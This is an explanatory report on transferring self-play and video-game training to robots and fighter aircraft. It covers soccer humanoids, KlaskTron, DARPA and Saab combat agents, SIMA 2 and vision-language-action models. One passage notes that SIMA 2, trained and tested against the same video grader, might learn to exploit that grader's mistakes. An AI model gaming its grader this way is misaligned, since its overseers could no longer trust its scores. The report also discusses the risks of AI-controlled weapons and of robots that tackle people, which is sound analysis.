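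Training took place in two stages in the MuJoCo simulator. In the first, one policy learned to get up from the floor, guided by poses from the robot's pre-programmed get-up routine. Another learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately. In the second stage, a new policy learned to combine these skills while playing against earlier copies of itself. Until this policy's predicted reward passed a set level, the training program also pushed it to imitate the get-up policy when the robot was on the floor and the scoring policy when the robot was upright.

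The first stage was necessary. When the researchers left it out and rewarded only goals, the agents learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When the researchers added a penalty for being on the ground, the agents got up and stood still.

The reward for the full game was a weighted sum:

| What the reward measured | Points |
|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | +1,000 |
| Conceding a goal | −1,000 |
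| Moving towards an opponent less than a metre away | Up to −1 per step |
| Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal penalty area | −0.5 per step |
| Moving forwards | +0.1 per step for each metre per second |
| Moving towards the ball | +0.05 per step for each metre per second |
| Staying upright | Up to +0.02 per step |
| Twisting force at the knees | −0.01 per step for each unit of force |

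The last two terms were meant to help the policy work on hardware. Leaning forwards made the simulated robot faster but often made the real one fall. Hard kicks and footfalls also broke the real robot's knee gears, so the researchers penalised strain on the knees.

The researchers also calibrated the simulator by measuring how one of the robot's motors responded under a known load. During training they varied the floor's friction, delayed the observations by 10 to 50 milliseconds, attached extra weights of up to half a kilogram and pushed the robot every few seconds. The policy then ran on the real robots with no further training. Agents trained without the variations and pushes fell every step or two on the real robots and could not score.

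The successful policy walked nearly three times as fast as the robot's scripted controller, turned four times as fast, and got up in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52. Its kick was slightly weaker than the scripted one from a standing start, but 34% faster with a run-up. Its fast turns were less reliable. It fell in 3 of 13 turning trials, while the scripted controller stayed upright in 10 consecutive trials.

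The robot also used tactics in matches on the real pitch. It placed itself between an attacker and its own goal, blocked shots and shielded the ball with its body. In one of several staged tests on the real robots, Haarnoja and colleagues placed a motionless opponent between the robot and the ball. The robot walked around the opponent in all 10 trials and scored in 9. When the opponent stood off to one side, the robot went directly to the ball and scored in 13 of 14 trials.

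The robot's route clearly depended on the opponent's position, but self-play may not explain much of this. The reward already penalised heading towards a nearby opponent, so walking around one is roughly what the researchers had asked for. The penalty did not rule out walking straight at an opponent, though, since doing so for two seconds would lose the robot at most 80 points, far less than a goal was worth.

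Shot-blocking is a better example of a tactic the policy discovered, because the reward had no term for standing in front of the goal. The counted trials took place in simulation, against an opponent that again stood still. The agent first moved between the ball and its own goal in 10 trials where the opponent had the ball, and went straight to the ball in 10 where the opponent was away from it. On real robots, the evidence for shot-blocking comes from watching matches, not from counted trials.

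To measure how much performance dropped in transfer, the researchers had the robot get up and score within ten seconds. It scored in 35 of 50 simulated attempts and 29 of 50 real ones. The difference is 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, so chance could explain it. On the real pitch, the robot got up and kicked the ball every time, so all 21 failures were shots that missed the goal.

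Two practical limits made the robots hard to use outside the laboratory. The simulator treated the motors as ideal, but the real robots' behaviour changed so much with battery charge that they could run for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time. The policy also depended on the tracking cameras. A preliminary version that used the robot's own camera scored all 10 of its simulated penalty kicks but only 6 of 10 real ones.

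### Soccer on a larger humanoid

In September 2026, the robotics company Skild AI announced a similar experiment with S1, its general-purpose robot model. S1 played more than 140 years of simulated soccer against recent versions of itself, according to the company's *Physical Self-Play* (2026). The DeepMind agent trained for about two and a half years of simulated time, including the training for both preparatory skills.

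S1's only objective during self-play was to score goals, but it had already practised soccer skills in drills. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years of Simulated* (2026) describes these drills, in which the model kicked and dribbled at different speeds and in different directions. Each drill had its own reward and a human movement to follow. Before the drills, S1 had learned from human videos and other recordings. Skild AI's approach therefore resembles DeepMind's in teaching basic skills before competition.

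Skild AI reports that the policy learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle without a separate reward for any of them. It also says the policy could barely walk in its first few simulated months. This is hard to reconcile with the policy having already practised dribbling in drills, unless the 140 years include those drills.

The company then ran the policy on a humanoid robot, and footage shows a Unitree G1 playing soccer with a person. Humanoids Daily reports Skild AI's claim that the policy can play against people and other robots. Takahashi (2026) adds in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer* that early games with four agents show passing and coordination.

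The announcement gives no scores, number of matches or rate of falls, so readers can't tell whether the real robot shields the ball and tackles as reliably as the simulated one or only did so in the best clips. It also omits how long training took, how much computing power it used and how many matches ran in parallel. It doesn't explain how the company moved the policy to the robot, though Humanoids Daily reported that those details were due in a later instalment.

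The missing details also matter for safety. DeepMind penalised its 3.5-kilogram robots for walking into each other. If goals were the only signal in S1's self-play, that stage had no such penalty. The same policy then controlled a much heavier robot facing a person. A soccer tackle doesn't have to involve hitting anyone, and Skild AI may have added safeguards on the robot itself. But unless something else in its training or control software did so, nothing would make a policy that learned to tackle simulated robots gentler with a human opponent.

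### Good tactics, poor aim

The most complete recent test of self-play on hardware uses the board game KLASK. Each player holds a magnet under the board to move a striker on top, and tries to hit a ball into the other player's goal. For *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) built a version at ETH Zurich in which motors move both magnets. A camera above the board tracks the ball and strikers, and the policy sets its striker's speed and direction. This version leaves out the small magnetic obstacles used in the commercial game.

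The reward gave 1 point for a goal and took away 1 for conceding or scoring an own goal. On its own, this produced passive players, so the researchers added smaller rewards for good positions and for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal, then gradually faded them out. The policy played against earlier versions of itself and met recent ones more often. An opponent saved i versions before the latest one had a relative weight of

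0.9ⁱ

so the training program chose a version from ten saves ago about 35% as often as the latest. Ramachandran and colleagues took this scheme from the work on OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent. It is one of the clearest examples of a method from a video game reaching a physical machine, although none of the Dota agent's weights came with it.

Their first attempts at transfer failed because policies trained with ideal motors sent commands that the real motors could not follow, even when the researchers had varied the friction and the ball's weight and bounce. The researchers then trained a motor model, as Hwangbo and colleagues had for ANYmal, using less than 25 minutes of recordings. Policies trained with this model worked on the real board immediately, without any random variation of the physics. DeepMind's robots, by contrast, had coped with idealised motors but failed without random variation,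 so what worked for one robot is a poor guide to what another will need.

On the real board, the policy switched between defending its goal and attacking, and it made defensive bank shots. It consistently scored against opponents that stood still or moved at random. It won one game out of ten against a recreational human player.

The details of those ten games suggest why. The robot averaged 7.4 blocks and 5 attacking strikes per game, but only 1.8 strikes went towards the goal. The policy often moved the striker in the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres. Part of the error arose because the striker lagged about 0.4 centimetres behind the magnet when changing direction. The rest came from the policy and from uncertainty in the camera's estimates of where the pieces were.

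A tactic can transfer even when the robot is too inaccurate to win with it. Blocking tolerates more error than shooting, since a defender only has to get in the way. A robot trained by self-play might be much better at obstructing someone than at hitting a small target.

Tactics also depend on how the ball behaves. In *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 to kick a ball into a goal, without an opponent or self-play. The robot first learned to imitate 13 recorded human kicks, then practised with the ball in different places.

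To match the simulated ball to a real one, the researchers dropped and rolled a ball on hard ground and on a soccer field, then adjusted its simulated bounce and friction until the two moved alike. They also added errors to the ball and goal positions during training. The errors grew with speed and distance, as they do for a real camera:

size of error = fixed minimum + speed ÷ a + distance ÷ b

where a and b are constants. They tested each version on the real robot with the ball in three positions, five times each:

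| Training | Goals on hard ground | Goals on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Without fitting the simulated ball | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Without position errors | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

Skipping the ball measurements made little difference on hard ground but ruined the kick on grass. The full method scored 91.3% of the time in simulation. Its higher score on hardware does not mean that reality was easier, because the simulated test included balls up to two metres ahead of the robot, while the real balls in this comparison were within about a metre.

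A soccer policy that learned to pass or bounce the ball off a wall would rely on these same properties. A pass that works with the simulated ball could lose possession on wet grass.

### From simulated dogfights to fighter aircraft

Combat aircraft are the most dangerous machines that agents trained in simulated contests have controlled. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another, and the winner then faced an experienced Air Force pilot in a simulator. The agent, which the company Heron Systems had trained with reinforcement learning, beat the pilot in all five rounds.

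The rules favoured the agent. It received its opponent's exact position, which a real fighter would have to estimate from its sensors, and the only weapons were guns. It also did well with head-on gun attacks at close range, which put no real aircraft at risk in the simulator. Air Force training rules forbid these attacks because the two aircraft might collide, so the tactic had to change before anyone could practise it with real aircraft.

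Real flights began in December 2022 with the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that software could fly it. At first the agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The test team reported some differences from the simulator but no major problems. In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a real F-16 with a human pilot.

DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacking ones, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control at any time, but did not need to during the dogfights.

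DARPA did not announce who won. The flights are strong evidence that agents trained in simulation can manoeuvre a real fighter against a human opponent within safety rules. They provide much less evidence about whether the agents' advantage in the 2020 simulator carried over to real aircraft. The amount of software work between flights also means that this was not a simple case of copying a policy from simulator to aircraft.

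The next tests, in Sweden, rehearsed combat beyond visual range, in which pilots rely on radar and other sensors because the opponent is too far away to see. The aircraft maker Saab reported that Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when the pilot should fire. On the third flight its opponent was a real Gripen D, and a safety pilot was ready to take over at any time.

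Tactics for long-range combat may transfer better than tactics for dogfighting. The agent can leave balance and fine control to the aircraft's existing flight software and concentrate on where to go and when to shoot. Spot's navigation policy similarly left walking to a separate controller. But long-range combat depends more on the sensors, because the agent has to act on radar tracks that may be late or wrong.

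Saab has since built its own agents, and announced on 3 November 2026 that they had flown the Gripen E. *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) reports that these flights began in 2025. AIFPA is the Artificial Intelligence Fighter Pilot Academy, Saab's name for its training programme. The agents learned in simulation, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that one controlled the aircraft autonomously in long-range combat scenarios.

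Sällström (2026) writes in *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen* that Saab wants such agents to advise pilots on tactics or to control uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. Shephard's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company is aiming for possible operational use within months. An uncrewed aircraft would have no safety pilot on board, so people would have to supervise it over a radio link or set its limits in advance.

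### How much engineering stands in the way?

The fighter programmes are the best available evidence for the threat model of deliberate use, in which people build game methods into weapons. They also show how much work this takes. Each team in these projects trained a policy for its own machine and connected it to real sensors and controls, rather than putting a finished game agent in control. Even DeepMind's small robots needed new driver software, because the standard version sometimes caused unpredictable delays. A long period of testing followed and uncovered problems that the simulator had not predicted, such as broken knee gears.

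This counts against the idea that a dangerous tactic might transfer from a game to a real machine by accident. It gives little reason to think that a government or company would fail if it wanted the tactic on a weapon and could pay for the work.

The work is also getting cheaper. KlaskTron costs less than $2,500 in parts and takes about 20 hours to build. Ten years earlier, a physical self-play experiment would probably have needed a well-funded laboratory. KlaskTron's simulator runs 20 million training steps in about 12 minutes on one gaming graphics card. Ramachandran and colleagues released the designs, training code and trained weights. Two students separately retrained the policy on different days and reached a similar standard of play.

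General tools are improving too. In November 2026, NVIDIA introduced Isaac Lab 3.0, a new version of its robot simulator, along with open benchmarks and software that uses AI agents to write robot programs. Docca (2026) writes in *Practice Makes Precise* that simulation is now helping researchers teach robots to align gears and connect cables. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these simulations, so it has an interest in making the work sound easy, but other groups can check the open benchmarks themselves. On the military side, Sällström cites a report in the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet that a new supercomputer will make development of Saab's agents much faster.

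Costs have fallen more for some parts of the job than for others. Ramachandran and colleagues still had to redesign the rewards before ordinary reinforcement learning produced a competent player, and they still had to record their own motors. A cheaper simulator does not reduce the price of a fighter aircraft or of the airspace and crews needed to test it. For the largest weapons, testing is probably still a bigger obstacle than training.

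Small drones and ground robots are easier to test, because a group could crash several and still afford to continue, and a failed test need not kill a pilot. Perception is the harder problem for them. DeepMind's robots and KlaskTron both played in small, fixed spaces where cameras supplied the positions of the ball and the opponent. Outdoors, a machine would have to find and follow an opponent with its own sensors, while that opponent might be hiding or moving in ways that no simulated copy of the policy did.

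## Can an agent trained on commercial video games control a robot?

A robot that has to find and follow someone outdoors must recognise what its camera shows and anticipate how the view will change as it moves. Commercial video games give an agent plenty of practice at both, and millions of people record themselves playing. Several groups have therefore tried training robots with games. Their results suggest that game training can help a policy steer a robot, or learn a task from fewer demonstrations. But in the best-documented tests, the policy also learned from robot data, and nobody put a finished game agent into a robot unchanged.

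### An agent that follows instructions in many games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents an agent that carries out typed instructions in 3D games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim. The agent is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini model. It receives the picture on the screen and an instruction, but no hidden information from the game, and writes its response as text in a fixed format. Ordinary software converts that text into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements.

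The developers first fine-tuned Gemini on recordings of people playing video games. For some recordings, one person gave live instructions while another played, so each instruction came before the actions it caused. They used Gemini Pro, a larger model, to add written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of recordings. They also mixed in some of Gemini's original training data to preserve its general knowledge.

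The agent then trained with reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved moment in a game, an instruction such as "craft a stone axe" and a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent earned reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about what it saw.

In the games used for training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, its 2024 predecessor, and nearly as often as experienced human players under the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without them. SIMA 2 nearly matched people at interacting with its surroundings and handling objects, but was further behind at gathering resources and combat. The developers attribute those gaps partly to the quick, precise control that fighting and hunting require.

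Both Gemini and the game training seem to have contributed to SIMA 2's performance. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks and Gemini Pro at 7%, even after the developers had worked hard on their instructions. SIMA 1 was trained on games but lacked Gemini's knowledge. In Minecraft, which the developers had kept out of both agents' game training, SIMA 1 completed two of 50 kinds of task and SIMA 2 completed 26. Gemini may not explain the whole gap, because the agents differed in other ways too. Gemini's own training data also probably included a great deal about Minecraft.

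People who had never played Minecraft succeeded in about 19% of attempts on a sample of these tasks. In ASKA, a newer Viking survival game that the developers also held out of training, first-time players succeeded in about 32%. The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching their level, but warns against a direct comparison because people often ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to fail because it explored badly.

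The developers then placed SIMA 2 in realistic-looking towns and landscapes generated by the world model Genie 3. Although it had trained only in games and research environments, it could find its way to particular places and objects. The developers give examples of this but no overall success rate. The test also covers only one part of the move to a robot, because the scenes looked like the real world but the agent still moved by keyboard and mouse, with no motors that could lag or body that could fall over.

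SIMA 2 can also practise without human players. One Gemini model proposes a task, the agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. At first, it reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA. After several rounds, it passed them all and averaged a higher score than experienced human players.

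Those scores need some caution because the developers used the same grader in training and in the test. They had adjusted its instructions to match human judgments, but the agent could still have learned to exploit the grader's remaining mistakes. Progress through ASKA is better evidence. With a person telling it what to do next, the improved agent got much further in the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour. Practice in Genie 3's towns also raised its scores on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

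A robot could use a similar training loop, since a video grader doesn't need access to a game's internal data. But a failed attempt in ASKA has almost no consequences, while a robot may break itself or something nearby. The SIMA Team did not test SIMA 2 on a robot, but suggests that it might eventually control physical machines through a keyboard and mouse. This is technically plausible for a robot like the Unitree G1, whose walking controller already accepts keyboard commands.

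### Recovering the buttons behind a video

Most gameplay videos online do not include a record of what the player pressed, so a policy trained on them has no actions to copy. NVIDIA's game-playing model NitroGen instead learned from videos that show the player's controller on screen. Software located the controller in each video and read the player's inputs from the picture, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to create universal AI agents for all worlds with NitroGen*.

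NVIDIA based NitroGen on a robot model, so its results are evidence about transfer from robots to games. Magne and colleagues found that NitroGen could fight in 3D action games, make precise movements in 2D platform games and explore unfamiliar levels. These results don't show that playing games would improve a robot. NVIDIA says the model outputs positions for two joysticks and the state of 17 buttons, so, like the shooter agent Pixels2Play, it would need a separate controller to move a robot.

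In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) used games to prepare a model for robot tasks. They wrote software that records the screen, keyboard and mouse with precise timing, and 14 people used it to record 335 hours of play across 31 games in a month. It took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to assemble DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations that *D2E* describes as similar in scale.

To use online videos as well, they trained an inverse dynamics model, which works out the player's action from the pictures before and after it. A policy has only the earlier pictures:

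policy: P(action at time t | pictures up to time t)

inverse dynamics model: P(action at time t | pictures up to time t + τ)

Here τ is how far the model's input extends into the future. Even a short extension makes the task much easier. Increasing τ from zero to 100 milliseconds raised the correlation between estimated and real sideways mouse movements, averaged over six games, from 0.11 to 0.80. It also raised accuracy on keyboard events from 39% to 73%.

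Looking ahead cannot resolve every case. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) points out that a game's camera may keep moving after the player lets go of the controls, and that different actions can produce the same picture. For example, steering may have no clear effect on the screen when a car is pressed against a wall. The inverse dynamics model also makes mistakes in unfamiliar games. Choi, Jung and colleagues measured its keyboard accuracy at only about 28% in a 2D game it had not been trained on.

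They nevertheless used the model to label another 1,055 hours of YouTube videos. Training the labelling model cost about $800, so this is a cheap way to add data, even if many of the labels are wrong.

### Does gameplay help a robot arm?

Choi, Jung and colleagues started with InternVL3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that could already process images and text. They trained it to predict the keyboard and mouse events in the game recordings. They trained one version on 259 hours of human recordings and another on those recordings plus the labelled YouTube videos.

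They then adapted both versions to robots. For arm tasks in the simulated benchmark LIBERO, the model received pictures from two cameras, readings of the arm's position and a written instruction. A new output layer produced arm movements in place of key presses, and the researchers trained it on demonstrations of the tasks. For comparison, they gave the same robot training to a version of InternVL3-1B that had no game training.

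| Test | Setting | No game training | Human recordings | Human recordings and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: arm tasks | Simulation | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Meta-World: arm tasks | Simulation | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS: navigation | Simulation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| SO101 arm: put a cube in a box | Physical robot | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The paper's two best-known results, 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS, come from simulations, and each used a different version of the model. The only physical test used the small SO101 arm, which had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box. All three policies learned from 208 demonstrations of that task.

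Each policy had 30 attempts on the physical arm, so the difference between 70% and 80% is three successes. Chance could easily explain that difference, which has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Choi, Jung and colleagues say that the test confirms effective transfer to real hardware, but acknowledge that a single task is limited evidence. The test shows that a game-trained model can learn to control a real arm, but not that the games made the model better at it.

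The LIBERO improvement is too large to dismiss in the same way, since it is based on 500 attempts in each of four groups of tasks. But more than four-fifths of it came from the one group that requires long sequences of actions. Success there rose from 54.2% to 93.6%, while the other groups improved by 1.4 to 5 percentage points. If game training mainly taught the model to carry out long sequences, other experiments should also show larger gains on tasks that require them.

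In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained InternVLA-A1.5, a model already designed to control robots, on about 223 hours of recordings of people playing 20 games. The model learned to predict the player's next actions and what the screen would show over the following second. The researchers then switched the model back to its robot-control outputs and fine-tuned it on LIBERO demonstrations.

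Average success rose from 85.9% without game training to 90.55% with it. The largest gains were 9.2 points on tasks with varied layouts and 6.8 points on tasks with varied objects. Success on the long tasks rose by only 2.4 points. Of the 40 tasks, success rose on 24, fell on 10 and stayed the same on six.

With game training, success rates rose sharply on some tasks and fell sharply on others. The game-trained policy put two mugs on the correct plates in 30 of 50 attempts, compared with 14 without game training. But when it had to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket, its successes fell from 42 to 24. No single skill from the games readily explains both results.

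The two projects found the benefit in different places, even though their game recordings overlapped and they used the same benchmark. Their models and training methods differed, so their results didn't have to agree. Part of the benefit may come from the additional training itself. Shan and colleagues gave both policies the same amount of robot training, but the game-trained policy had already received 12,400 extra updates. They say their comparison can't separate the value of the games from the value of those updates. The comparison in *D2E* has the same limitation.

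Repeating the whole procedure several times would also help. Many attempts give a precise success rate for one trained policy, but another training run with the same data might produce a somewhat better or worse policy. Shan and colleagues trained only one policy for each group of tasks and starting model, so they make no claim of statistical significance.

### A cooking game and a real humanoid

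The clearest physical comparison comes from a game made to produce robot data. In *From Gameplay to Policy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built Project Kitchen, a virtual-reality cooking game that people play with their bare hands. The game unlocks new cuisines and tells a story to keep people playing. As they play, the software records the positions of 26 joints in each hand, the positions of objects, and when the player grasps or releases something.

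A robot's gripper is too different from a person's fingers to copy the players' hand movements, so the researchers extracted two simpler kinds of information from each grasp. The first was where the player took hold of the object, marked in the images from the preceding 1.5 seconds. The second was how the hand then moved and turned, relative to its position at the moment of contact.

They used 10 hours of gameplay to train a network to predict both from a single image. For example, given a picture of a bowl, it might highlight two places on the rim where a hand could grip. A separate robot policy receives these suggestions along with its usual observations, but it still has to learn from robot demonstrations how to move the arm and close the gripper.

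Li, Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid with a two-fingered gripper. The robot learned three tasks (moving an object, pouring and using a tool) from ten remote-controlled demonstrations each. With 20 attempts per task, policies with game pretraining succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts, compared with 28 for the same design without it.

That difference is about 22 percentage points, with a standard error of 9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The game-trained policy did better on all three tasks. A plain policy without the extra network succeeded in 30 attempts, which suggests that the benefit came from what the network learned in the game rather than from the policy's larger size.

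The benefit of game data may shrink as robot data becomes easier to obtain. In simulated tests, the game data raised average success by 10 points when each task had five demonstrations, but by only 4.3 points when it had 50. This makes sense if a robot would eventually learn the same things from demonstrations alone. In another test with five demonstrations, removing information about where to grasp lowered success by 7.7 points, and removing information about the hand's later movement lowered it by 3.1.

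Project Kitchen is a very different game from an ordinary commercial one. Players reach for objects with their own hands, and the software records exactly where they take hold, whereas players of a shooter or survival game usually pick things up by pressing a key. The result is therefore good evidence that gameplay can help a real robot, but much weaker evidence that recordings of Counter-Strike or Minecraft would help one.

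Practice in a simulation of the robot's own task can help even more. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm had to move a chess king from one square to another. After 128 real demonstrations, a policy first trained in simulation succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts, while one that started from the same general robot model without the simulated training succeeded in two. With 32 demonstrations, the scores were seven and zero. The tasks are too different to compare these gains directly with those from the cooking game. But engineers who can simulate the task they want may have little reason to prefer hours of commercial gameplay.

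### Eight minutes of robot data

The start-up General Intuition is betting that commercial games will be useful because they offer much more data. Its recordings come from Medal, a company with the same parent, whose app lets players save and share clips of their games. Medal also records the player's button presses, so General Intuition doesn't have to guess them from the video. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that the app has more than 17 million monthly players, who are on track to upload 3 billion clips a year.

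The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) describes training robots on video game data as an alternative to collecting hundreds or thousands of hours of real-world data. General Intuition also builds world models from gameplay, in which its agents can practise. Takahashi's *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models* (2026) reports that the company has started making its models available to others.

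General Intuition's best-known demonstration uses a large four-legged robot. Silicon Canals reports that the robot moved around an office using only a front camera while people walked through and objects appeared in its way. i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* adds that the same model was playing a game similar to Fortnite on a nearby screen. The company had adapted the model to the robot with eight minutes of real-world robot data.

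According to i-SCOOP, those eight minutes came from the street, not the office. Someone could therefore describe the demonstration as zero-shot because the office was new to the model. But the company had already fine-tuned the model to control a robot, so this was not zero-shot transfer by the usual standard in robotics.

The robot explored by default and occasionally clipped a chair leg or a bin. Exploration is a forgiving task because the robot has no destination it can fail to reach. Measuring how well it navigates would require giving it a series of destinations and counting its arrivals and collisions.

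The demonstration also doesn't show how much the games helped. Eight minutes is very little robot data, so the model must have learned most of what it needed beforehand, but some of that could have come from any large collection of video. The best test would be to train an otherwise identical model that had never seen games on the same eight minutes, much as Li, Zhu and colleagues did with their humanoid. It would also be useful to test a model trained on the same game clips without the button presses, because the company's main argument is that recorded actions teach things that video alone cannot.

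General Intuition's model only had to choose a direction and speed for a robot with its own walking controller, such as Spot. i-SCOOP reports that the company has also tested the model on drones. A drone's standard flight controller can similarly accept simple steering commands and calculate how fast each propeller should turn.

### What a game recording leaves out

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who studies AI and games, has said that reality is "both harder and easier than video games". It is harder partly because a robot can't open a door by pressing a single button. It has to find the handle, grip it, turn it and pull hard enough. Reality is easier in that a robot keeps the same body from one room to the next and gravity never changes, whereas the same key may make a character jump in one game and open a bag in another.

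Visual perception is probably the easiest ability to transfer from games to robots. SIMA 2 could recognise places in realistic scenes after training on stylised ones, and the network trained on the cooking game could find useful grip points in real camera images. But both relied partly on a model already trained on a large collection of ordinary images. The games may have done more to teach them which parts of an image matter for acting than how to recognise objects.

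Navigation is also a good candidate for transfer, because the view changes in similar ways in a game and on a robot. In both, the scene moves right when the camera turns left, and nearby objects move across the picture faster than distant ones when the camera moves sideways. The results in *D2E* are consistent with this. Adding the YouTube recordings improved navigation by 8 points but lowered the arm's success on LIBERO from 96.6% to 92.2%. Choi, Jung and colleagues suggest that navigation depends more on high-level planning, for which rough labels are good enough, while handling objects requires precise examples.

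A policy can still learn the wrong habits from a game character's body. In many games, a character that walks into a table slides along its edge, so the policy might learn to turn corners too tightly. This could be one reason General Intuition's robot sometimes hit the furniture. The policy would need data from the robot itself to learn how wide the robot is and how long it takes to stop.

There is less direct evidence that game-trained models learn to predict the effects of actions in a way that helps robots. The idea is reasonable, since both a player and a robot have to anticipate what will happen if they move forward. Shan and colleagues trained their model on this kind of prediction but didn't test it separately from predicting the player's key presses, so their improvement could have come from either kind of prediction or from the extra training.

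None of these experiments shows that joint commands transfer from a commercial game to a robot. Choi, Jung and colleagues trained a new output layer for their arm, and Shan and colleagues returned to outputs that already suited a robot. Even the cooking game, which tracked players' hands, supplied only suggestions about where to grip and move next. The G1 learned its movements from demonstrations on the robot.

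The recordings contain no information about force. A key press looks the same in the data whether the character picks up a feather or an anvil, and the game attaches either one to the character's hand without calculating a grip. A robot that squeezes a glass too weakly will drop it, and one that squeezes too hard may break it. More hours of the same recordings would not help, because the player never had to decide how hard to squeeze.

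## What do foundation models change?

Recordings of robots at work include the commands that moved each joint, which game recordings lack, but they are slow and expensive to make because someone has to operate the robot. Developers therefore often start with a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data such as web pages or video, and adapt it with a smaller amount of robot data. This leaves the robot less to learn from scratch. A single model can now work with games, conversations and robots, which also weakens one objection to the idea that something learned in a game could transfer to a robot.

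### From a picture to a movement

Many general-purpose robot models are vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Hong and Ren (2026), in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, set out the steps for OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms:

1. Two pretrained vision networks divide the camera image into 256 patches and describe each patch with a list of numbers.
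2. A small connecting network converts these lists into the format that a language model uses for words.
3. The language model, a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, receives the converted image together with the instruction.
4. It outputs seven action tokens, which take the place of words in its answer.
5. A fixed procedure converts the tokens into seven numbers that tell the arm how to move and turn and what to do with its gripper.

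The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle starts again. The language model chooses the tokens one after another, just as it would choose the words of a sentence:

P(all seven tokens | image, instruction) = P(token 1 | image, instruction) × P(token 2 | image, instruction, token 1) × …

and so on up to the seventh. Developers can therefore keep the pretrained network almost unchanged and train it on robot demonstrations instead of text.

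Producing one small movement at a time is slow, so many newer models output a short run of movements, called an action chunk. Some use a separate part of the network to generate these movements. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7, a model from the US start-up Physical Intelligence, uses a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to process the images and instruction, and an 860-million-parameter "action expert" to generate the motion.

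Two Google models from 2023 established the approach. PaLM-E fed camera images and sensor readings into a language model, which wrote plans for a robot in words. RT-2 produced movements as tokens. It could carry out an instruction such as moving a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it had learned the movement from robot data and her face from the web.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

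"Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" is too vague an instruction for a model that outputs a second or two of movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, divides the job between a planner model and an action model. The planner looks up the itinerary and weather forecast, selects the clothes and sends the action model an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model turns this into movements, and the planner checks whether the step worked before sending the next one. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoid robots divide the work this way.

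The action model can also write out intermediate steps, such as "move the gripper to the left", before the robot moves. The Gemini Robotics Team found that this improved the model's progress on long tasks. It also lets people check what the robot is about to do, if the text matches the movement that follows.

Google DeepMind's newer action model controls a humanoid's whole body, while the earlier ones controlled only the upper body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a test in which an Apollo 2 robot walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it a few steps to some shelves and put it in a bin on the bottom shelf. Parada says its movement speed still needs work.

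Gemini Robotics 2's skill varies widely between tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's results. A humanoid with five-fingered hands scored 92% at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% at screwing one in. Screwing it in requires the robot to line up the threads first, which may explain much of the gap. The same humanoid scored 40% at sealing a ziplock bag, while a pair of arms with simple grippers, using the same model weights, scored 89.6% at precise insertion. A simpler hand can evidently offset much of a task's difficulty.

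### Predicting the video first

A model pretrained on text and still images may recognize a shoelace without having learned how it moves when someone pulls it. In *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026), the Harvard computer scientist Yilun Du says that "Language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves". Du's team and several others therefore start with models trained to generate video.

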